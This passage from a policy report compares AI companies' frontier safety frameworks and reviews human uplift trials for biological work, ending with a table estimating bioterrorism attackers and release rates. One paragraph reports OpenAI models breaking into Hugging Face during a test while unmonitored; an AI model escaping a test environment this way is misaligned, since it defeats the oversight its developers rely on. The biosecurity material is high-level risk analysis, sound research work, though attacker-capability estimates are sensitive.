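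That incentive is a weakness of any rule that ties expensive consequences to a test result. But a threshold with a fixed consequence at least gives outsiders something definite to check. An overall judgement can cover more of what matters, but it is much harder to prove wrong. Under the new policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will in effect be judging its own work.

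The rewrite also narrowed the policy by removing radiological and nuclear weapons and a reference to cyber operations as a capability under active assessment. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy, but Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic.

### Two frameworks at OpenAI

OpenAI's preference for testing the model begins with its choice of risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of which dates from 15 April 2025, the company closely tracks a capability only if the associated risk meets five criteria:

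1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Capability tests can measure something that closely follows the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

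The second criterion excludes any danger that testers cannot measure in a model, however large the danger. The fifth roughly accounts for society's response by excluding slow harms that institutions could repair. This amounts to dropping risks for which *m*, the share of harm averted in the misuse formula, is high. But OpenAI makes that judgement about a whole category of risk and does not have to estimate *m* again for each model.

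OpenAI moved persuasion and other risks out of the framework in 2025. It still forbids using its products for political manipulation and investigates abuse, but it argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". One could instead conclude that a risk that depends so heavily on society calls for an assessment of society.

For the risks it does track, OpenAI specifies both the user and the baseline for comparison. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests that approximate the threshold on every model the framework covers. It conducts "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies with human participants, only if its Safety Advisory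 Group, an internal committee, wants more evidence. A model can therefore pass without evidence of what people achieve with it, although the committee can ask for such evidence.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its duties under Californian and European rules. OpenAI says its older framework remains the foundation. The newer one adopts the Californian threshold, so the company now uses two definitions of severe harm, with financial thresholds that differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

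The newer document also lists a wider range of evidence, including outside research, market analyses, experience with other models, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it still grades models by tiers that describe what the models can do, and the upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. An assessor may learn much about attackers and defenders from the additional sources, but the tiers include no scale for recording it.

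In both documents, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might get out of a model. It therefore adds safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a release might no longer hold. In principle, these could include changes in the outside world, such as the failure of a defence that the justification relied on.

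In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The company had based its level of monitoring partly on its estimate of the model's abilities, so the same mistake weakened both the assessment and the protection.

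On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes different protections for each stage of use: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse at scale once the public can use it. This makes the conditions of use part of the assessment, at least inside the company.

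### When Google DeepMind looks beyond the model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026) is unusually clear about when other evidence starts to count. The company first compares a model with a set of capability levels. If the model reaches none of them, the company considers the risk acceptable and can stop the inquiry. This policy applies the rule that a low enough upper bound settles the matter.

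If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company must judge the risk that remains after its safeguards. It may consider how many people will have access, what comparable models are already available, and how often people have attempted similar misuse and with what results. Evidence about past attempts helps in estimating *A*, the number of attempts a year. The framework allows weaker safeguards when such attempts are rare.

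Google DeepMind's levels cover more than the tests that detect them. For weapons, a model reaches the main level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Read literally, that definition covers every factor in the misuse formula, including the number of attackers and society's response. But to find out whether a model is near the level, Google DeepMind relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test the model in scenarios drawn from the company's threat models.

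For AI research, Google DeepMind instead looks at results. One of its levels applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development well beyond its historical rate. The company explains that outsiders might work harder than its own testers to get help with a weapon, but are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. Its own rate of progress is therefore good evidence of what the model can contribute. This works because the company is itself the user and can observe the results, which it could not do if the user were a terrorist.

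Google DeepMind considers defenders mainly when it reasons about theft. Well-funded states might try to steal a model that greatly helped with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind nonetheless recommends only moderately strong security for the model's weights, because automated defence and "social adaptation" could soften the effects of a leak, and stricter measures would slow innovation. It recommends the same level of security for a model that helps with biological or chemical weapons, because the people who would gain most from such a model are poor at stealing one. It says a leak could still be very damaging, since defences against some of these weapons are hard to build.

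These are claims about attackers and defenders, and they could be wrong. If companies patched their systems more slowly than Google DeepMind assumes, the case for moderate security would weaken, even if the model stayed the same. The framework explains the reasoning for each risk in a sentence or two and does not require anyone to measure how fast defenders adapt.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, gives a rough idea of where the effort goes in practice. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has about one page of threat modelling and five on whether the model reaches the main capability level. The part on harmful manipulation has about one page of threat modelling and eleven on capability. Length is a poor measure of care, because a good threat model can be short. In the part on loss of control, Google adds a separate overall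 assessment of about ten pages, which also discusses key assumptions.

### What legal and government rules add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the law largely leaves the method to the company. A developer whose framework consisted of capability tests and safeguards could comply if it described them honestly and carried them out as described.

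The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to gathering information that does not come from the model, working out how each risk could unfold, estimating its probability and severity, and continuing to monitor after release. The chapter's list of sources of risk includes the balance between offence and defence, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. This comes close to requiring *A*, though a signatory can still respond with a paragraph of judgement.

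Developers may be able to meet such a requirement on paper with little effort. METR (2025) wrote a template they can adapt, drawn mainly from the safety chapter and partly from SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidance on AI misuse. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers first describe the threats that concern them and then measure the model.

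The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 and also voluntary, covers who checks the companies' work. The White House announced its deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors may make it harder for a company to ignore its own procedures. Whether they also check that those procedures cover the right things depends on standards that do not yet exist.

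| Document | Actors | Uplift | Defenders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | People with basic training; well-funded teams | For novel weapons, compared with the AI of 2023 | No specific item | Other developers' risk, if used to justify going ahead |
| OpenAI, Preparedness 2 | Novices and experts | Compared with the tools of 2021 | Balance of attack and defence, as a reason for the cyber threshold | Whether harm can be remedied, when choosing risks |
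| OpenAI, Governance | Novices, experts, small organisations | Compared with the tools of 2021 for known weapons | How well protected the targets are | Outside research; incidents |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | People with low to medium resources, for weapons | Compared with no generative AI | Considered when setting security | Social adaptation; past misuse |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Number, capacity and motivation | Lower barriers or greater impact | Balance of offence and defence | Information from outside the model |
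| SB 53 | Left to the developer | Excludes help already public | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

The baselines in the uplift column differ enough to change a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice's chance of completing some task is 2% with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best AI of 2023 and 8% with a new model. The new model adds six percentage points to the 2021 baseline but only three to the 2023 one. If the baseline moved forward each year, every model would look almost harmless, because each would add only a little to the one before. Fixing the year avoids this, but the baseline then no longer reflects the tools people have, and the comparison gets harder to run as people forget how to work without AI.

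### Allowing for competitors

All three companies' frameworks allow them to consider what rivals have already released, though under different conditions. For this, the frameworks require evidence that the companies could not get by testing their own models.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind lists rivals' models among the factors that can make a release acceptable, reasoning that its own model would add little risk if a similar model with weak safeguards is already available. It does not separately require an announcement when it relies on this argument.

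Anthropic has the most elaborate procedure for taking competitors into account. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and bases a decision partly on what competitors are doing, it must compare their models and protections with its own in its Risk Report, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If competitors' actions play a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve.

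OpenAI's promise to keep its standards above the other developer's still allows it to lower them towards that developer's level. If several companies followed the same rule, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer. Anthropic's procedure does not remove this pressure either, but it requires the company to acknowledge it.

The comparisons also depend on facts that competitors have good reasons to keep secret, such as how well their safeguards resist attack. Anthropic has separately promised to match its rivals' protections in certain circumstances, but concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether those circumstances apply.

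### Why the model stays at the centre

Most of these documents now mention attackers and some mention defenders, but model tests still dominate, partly because of time pressure. In 2025 OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often than ever and so needed evaluations that could keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

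Automated tests suit a fast schedule because staff can rerun them on every new version and compare the scores. Google DeepMind uses short versions of its early warning tests to confirm that an updated model is still below a capability level. Developers cannot repeat a laboratory study with volunteers for each update, and they may have a better model by the time the study is finished.

Fixing tests in advance has only a limited advantage. Anthropic stopped doing so partly because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and a score on last year's test is of limited use once testers have found a better one. Anthropic also now publishes its Risk Reports on a separate schedule from its models, which gives its assessors more time to examine evidence that tests leave out. The drawback is that a model may be released before the fullest account of its risk,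 although Anthropic has to publish a shorter analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

Cost has the same effect. OpenAI describes biological laboratory studies as "resource-intensive" evaluations. Evidence about how a model behaves in use can also be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds about 20% to the computing needed. A company will usually pay for this kind of evidence only when a cheaper test has given it cause for concern. That order makes sense if the cheaper test rarely misses a danger, but when a model's score is unremarkable and the danger lies in how people use it, nobody will commission the study that would have found the danger.

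Secrecy also hinders assessment, because the people who know most about attackers and defences often cannot share what they know. OpenAI stopped closely tracking nuclear and radiological risks in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. Anthropic may withhold parts of a Risk Report to protect trade secrets or to keep dangerous details from attackers. Version 3.4 of its framework requires it to show the complete text to at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions promised it to everyone with ordinary clearance.

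Outside reviewers could examine information that the public cannot see, but few people are qualified to do so. Anthropic notes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing reports like its own. It wants reviewers who understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and whose income does not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. Its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, such as when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out a great deal.

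OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes an arrangement in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under agreed rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. This could make the evidence on those subjects considerably more trustworthy. OpenAI will learn little about who might attack or whether a hospital could cope, because it has not asked the groups to study those questions.

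Hospitals, DNA suppliers, software companies and police forces each know something about their own part of society's defences, but no institution is responsible for combining this knowledge into an overall estimate that an AI developer could use. A developer could attempt its own estimate, but even with unlimited time and money it would have no authority to demand the data, and it could do little to fix any weaknesses it found.

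OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to take on some of this work in cybersecurity by requiring developers, services that run models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they each control, and by strengthening the public institutions involved. OpenAI believes that defenders have a brief advantage before the most powerful offensive abilities become widely available. How long it lasts depends on how quickly thousands of separate organisations repair their systems, which no developer's framework currently requires anyone to assess.

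## Testing whether AI helps people do dangerous biological work

Laboratory studies with human participants give the most direct evidence of how much AI helps people do biological work, but company frameworks mostly treat them as optional. Researchers give one group an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups do the same work. Few such trials exist, and most are small. In the largest, AI made no clear difference to what novices achieved in the lab, although leading models had by then outscored most experts on written virology questions. Biosecurity researchers have spent much of 2026 debating the reasons.

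### How an uplift trial works

The participants should resemble the people in the threat model. If the concern is that AI will help novices, researchers recruit people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assign them to work with or without AI, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The group without AI needs search engines, textbooks and videos, because otherwise the comparison would exaggerate how much AI helps.

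Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a good result came from the person's judgement or from a person passing on the model's answer. Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift ratio = score of people with AI ÷ score of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. The ratio is easy to read but depends heavily on the baseline. If the internet group scores 25%, even perfect scores with AI give a ratio of only 4. If nobody in the internet group succeeds, a single success with AI makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has enabled someone to do something they couldn't do before, but in a group of ten, one success could also be luck.

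Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a harmless substitute task. A trial's value depends on how well success at that task predicts success at making a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as the expertise, materials and time they need, then checking whether results on one task predict results on others with similar ratings. Extrapolating from the most realistic safe task to an actual weapon remains a matter of judgement.

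A trial has to last long enough for participants to learn. A few hours may be enough for written questions, but a novice needs weeks to learn to handle living cells. Researchers also have to choose the endpoint, the result by which they will judge the trial, before they see any data. Completing a whole job is the endpoint closest to real danger, but few novices manage it. More of them complete single steps, which makes the groups easier to compare, but someone who completes nine steps out of ten still hasn't made the final product.

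Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It rises with the number of participants and is usually low when successes are rare. Suppose three of ten participants succeed with AI and one of ten without it. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that wide in its favour would arise about 29% of the time, so the researchers could conclude very little from the apparent threefold uplift.

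Behavioural scientists often accept 80% statistical power. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also object when researchers treat finding no significant difference as showing safety. A developer that wants to claim safety should instead use an equivalence test, in which it states in advance the largest uplift it would tolerate and then shows that the data rule out anything larger.

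### Plans and answers on a screen

The cheapest trials test only planning. In 2025 Anthropic had novices draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 2.53 times, below its threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures. The trial still contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stronger protections, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

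A plan that earns 63% of the marks but contains one fatal error will fail if someone carries it out as written, so a plan's score is not its probability of success. But a real attacker could discover the error by trying the plan and then ask the model for help, which participants in a planning trial can't do.

Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published trials of harmful uplift. Most of those with usable figures involved planning or written research:

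| Trial | Task | Uplift ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Plan a biological attack | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research steps towards a biological threat | 1.15 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first trial | Plan to acquire a weapon | 2.1 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later trial | Plan to acquire a weapon | 1.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plan to acquire a weapon | 1.7 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Plan to acquire a weapon | 2.5 | Yes |
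| Claude Opus 4 | Reconstruct a virus | 1.82 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | 1.97 | Not stated |

The ratios rose from about 1 in 2024 to about 2 in 2025, but the tasks, scoring and participants also changed, so better models may not account for all of the rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a significant uplift in one trial but not in another, which suggests that these figures are unstable. Vaccaro and colleagues could not find sample sizes for the Anthropic trials in the table.

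Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, ran a broader study. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI users could consult several leading models of the time and check one against another. After statistical adjustment, the AI users' accuracy was just over 17%, about 3.4 times the roughly 5% for people with only the internet. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which means the AI users' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times those of the internet-only group.

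On three of the four task sets with an expert baseline, novices with AI outscored experts who had the internet but no AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored even higher when they worked alone. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49, while novices with AI scored 0.25. Testing the model alone would have overstated what these novices achieved but been a fair guide to what they could have achieved by copying the best model's answers.

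AI gave no uplift on one task set, where people with it scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect this removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, so the result is only weak evidence. Safeguards seem to have hindered the AI users little, since almost 90% gave no sign of difficulty getting round them.

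### Eight weeks at the bench

A good answer from an AI may be of little use to someone who can't recognise a dying cell culture. A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether AI helps novices with hands-on work. About ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The results slightly favoured the AI group, but the difference was not significant. The pilot was most useful for its lessons on how to run such studies, which can take months to plan and carry out.

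*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by the research nonprofit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. All took a four-hour course in using AI before an independent statistician randomly divided them into groups. They then worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself.

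Staff gave participants goals and a stock list that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions. The internet group could read online forums but not post questions, and firewalls blocked its access to AI. The AI group could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

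The team had registered its main endpoint in advance, which was completing all three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759).

So few participants succeeded that the true effect could be almost anything short of very large. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

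People with AI generally did slightly better on the individual tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports success rates of 69% with AI and 55% without for growing cells, and 18% and 12% for producing the virus. For assembling DNA, the rates were 16% with AI and 18% without. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample, but the difference in growing cells was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

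Signs of uplift were more consistent for intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main endpoint.

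About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group finished all three core tasks. Multiplying the success rates for the individual tasks gives much lower figures, about 2% and 1%. The gap arises partly because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus, but it also suggests that the same few people tended to succeed at everything. A trial of 153 volunteers can measure how the average novice performs reasonably well, but it provides little evidence about how much AI helps exceptional novices.

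Most forecasters had expected AI to help far more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of novices would finish with AI and 12% without. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, said 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. But the survey gives reason for caution about assessments that rest on expert opinion, since people who knew the laboratory work well overestimated both how easily novices would learn it and how much AI would help.

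### Wrong advice

The AI group did worse on only one of the five tasks, assembling DNA. One might have expected AI to help most with this task, because much of it can be done on a computer. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock of DNA fragments and pick a suitable method of joining them.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that of the 60 people who ordered any materials, 27 had used a wrong combination of fragments in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method, which left 29 with an approach that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered several fragments, with the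 right ones among them. Only 12 produced the right DNA, so the original count made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle.

The path from the whole AI group to the 12 successes is therefore a product of three fractions:

12/77 = (60/77) × (29/60) × (12/29) ≈ 0.78 × 0.48 × 0.41

More than half of the participants who ordered materials had made mistakes before their manual skill could affect the outcome. The models' advice had often misled them, and Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Wrong advice therefore explains part of the null result.

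How much it explains is harder to judge. If all 60 had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group that used the internet alone. This is probably an overestimate, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at lab work, and Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate. The calculation also covers only one of the three core tasks.

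Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. These findings are about the models' advice and don't show how people would use it. A novice still has to ask, believe the answer and carry it out. In the 2025 trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

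### How strong a barrier hands-on skill is

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach, such as the touch needed to handle cells without contaminating them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes the best-known argument that the need for such knowledge, and for organisations that preserve it, has long hindered would-be weapon makers. If she is right, a novice may still fail even with a model that can explain every step. Some readers took the 2025 trial as confirmation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a movement instead of just describing it.

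Jia, Bostock and Mak criticise this view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which SecureBio published in October 2026. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They say a person can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common failure, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which many thousands of students acquire every year.

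The trial supports them on one point, growing human cells. Experts had expected this to be hard for beginners because it depends on touch and a trained eye, but 55% of the internet group managed it without a teacher. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach to DNA assembly still failed, as did most of those who tried to produce the virus. Students in a degree course also have teachers and working procedures, so the number who graduate is weak evidence about what someone could do alone and in secret.

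The central question is whether the simplest route to catastrophe needs only basic skills, and no harmless trial can settle it. Jia and colleagues can defend the claim that it does only in general terms, because the details would help an attacker. SecureBio also took part in the computer study and the reanalysis, so the three pieces of work are less independent than they might seem.

Current models also have trouble with expert-level judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. The grading treated the laboratory's own decision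 as correct, so an equally sensible alternative could lose marks. Even so, a novice who relied on such an agent when an experiment failed in an unfamiliar way would often get poor guidance, though a trained biologist could get better guidance by supplying the hint.

### Novices and experts

The main objection to the trials described so far is that they test the wrong people. A novice has to get through every step, while a trained biologist may be missing only one, so experts should be the first to gain the ability to cause a catastrophe with AI's help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts can also use AI to work in a neighbouring field they never studied.

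The planning trials give some support to this view. OpenAI's 2024 trial tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with 33 participants in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

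The ratio in the Anthropic trial is about 1.7, lower than the 2.53 for novices with the much weaker Opus 4. Experts start from a higher baseline, so the same gain in points gives a smaller ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a trained biologist's from 10% to 15%. The novice's ratio is twice the biologist's, but the biologist's chance rises by 25 times as many percentage points. Novices would add more to the expected number of successes only if more than 25 times as many of them tried. A developer that reports only the ratio can therefore make the more dangerous group look less affected.

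There is little evidence on how much AI helps experts with laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that working researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. That fits the pattern among novices, but the report concerns ordinary research and was not an uplift trial. No laboratory trial of trained biologists comparable to Active Site's seems to have been published.

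Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the 2025 trial, writes in an essay for METR that trials of experts doing novel research are difficult to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, novel research has no established procedure to score them against, and a study of dangerous novel work needs much closer supervision. He wants teams to start piloting such trials now, because working out the methods will take several attempts.

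Despite this objection, the novice trials are relevant. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known weapons concern people with a basic technical background. Four fifths of the participants in the 2025 trial came from scientific or technical fields, half of them from biology or a closely related field, so they were fairly similar to the people those thresholds describe. A developer could reasonably use the trial as evidence for those thresholds. The trial is much less relevant to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns a well-funded team of recent PhDs, so a developer would need some other kind of evidence for that one.

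### What a null result supports, and for how long

The 2025 trial makes a very large uplift unlikely for novices who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial might need to detect. The trial's confidence interval excludes an uplift of that size but does not exclude a doubling. An assessor who had assumed from written tests that AI could already turn students into capable virologists would have good reason to lower their estimate of *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

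The trial's estimate could be too low for several reasons. The trial lasted eight weeks, but a determined person could spend a year. Outside developers may build better tools around a model after its release, and people get better at using AI with practice. For such reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The estimate could also be too high, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

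The result also goes out of date quickly. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and another six months passed before Hong and colleagues published. By then, a developer deciding on a release had evidence about models it had already replaced. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with wrong advice, and 7% now looks low.

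There is little published evidence on how much 2026 models help people. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview tested planning by experts, so it cannot show what a novice would now achieve in a laboratory. No team seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Righetti proposes running a large laboratory trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. In his experience, staffing was a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work. Once a team has recruited its participants, adding another model costs relatively little.

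Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with a statistical formula that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. Fitting the formula requires several trials that measured both uplift and benchmark scores, but there is only one large trial of laboratory work, and written tests predicted its result poorly. The SecureBio–RAND reanalysis suggests an easier check. A developer could give each new model the questions that participants asked in 2025 and count how many of the earlier models' errors it repeats. Once a model gives sound advice where earlier models went wrong, the 2025 result is no longer good evidence that novices would fail with it.

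Righetti says his six-month schedule suits only releases that the developer can reverse, which excludes models whose weights are public. For reversible releases, he argues, a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

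## Estimating who would attack and how likely they are to succeed

A laboratory trial can show how often novices succeed at a set of tasks. To estimate how much a model's release would raise the chance of an attack, an assessor also needs to know how many people could attempt one, how many of them would want to, and what would happen if one succeeded. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that research had barely touched these questions. The chatbot studies they reviewed mostly tested whether AI helped people find information and plan, and they knew of none that connected those findings to the later stages of an attack. They called for "whole-chain risk analysis", which would also cover materials, specialised skills and laboratories. Their view that current models posed no immediate risk concerned systems such as GPT-4 and is now out of date, but assessors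 still can't read the probability of an attack from a higher test score.

### Six estimates multiplied together

Righetti's GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) works through one threat model from start to finish. In it, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose such small groups partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. His estimate leaves out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax, so he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

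He divides potential attackers by education and estimates four quantities for each group. The last row of the table multiplies his central figures:

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Chance of making the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
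| Able people who try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Releases per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

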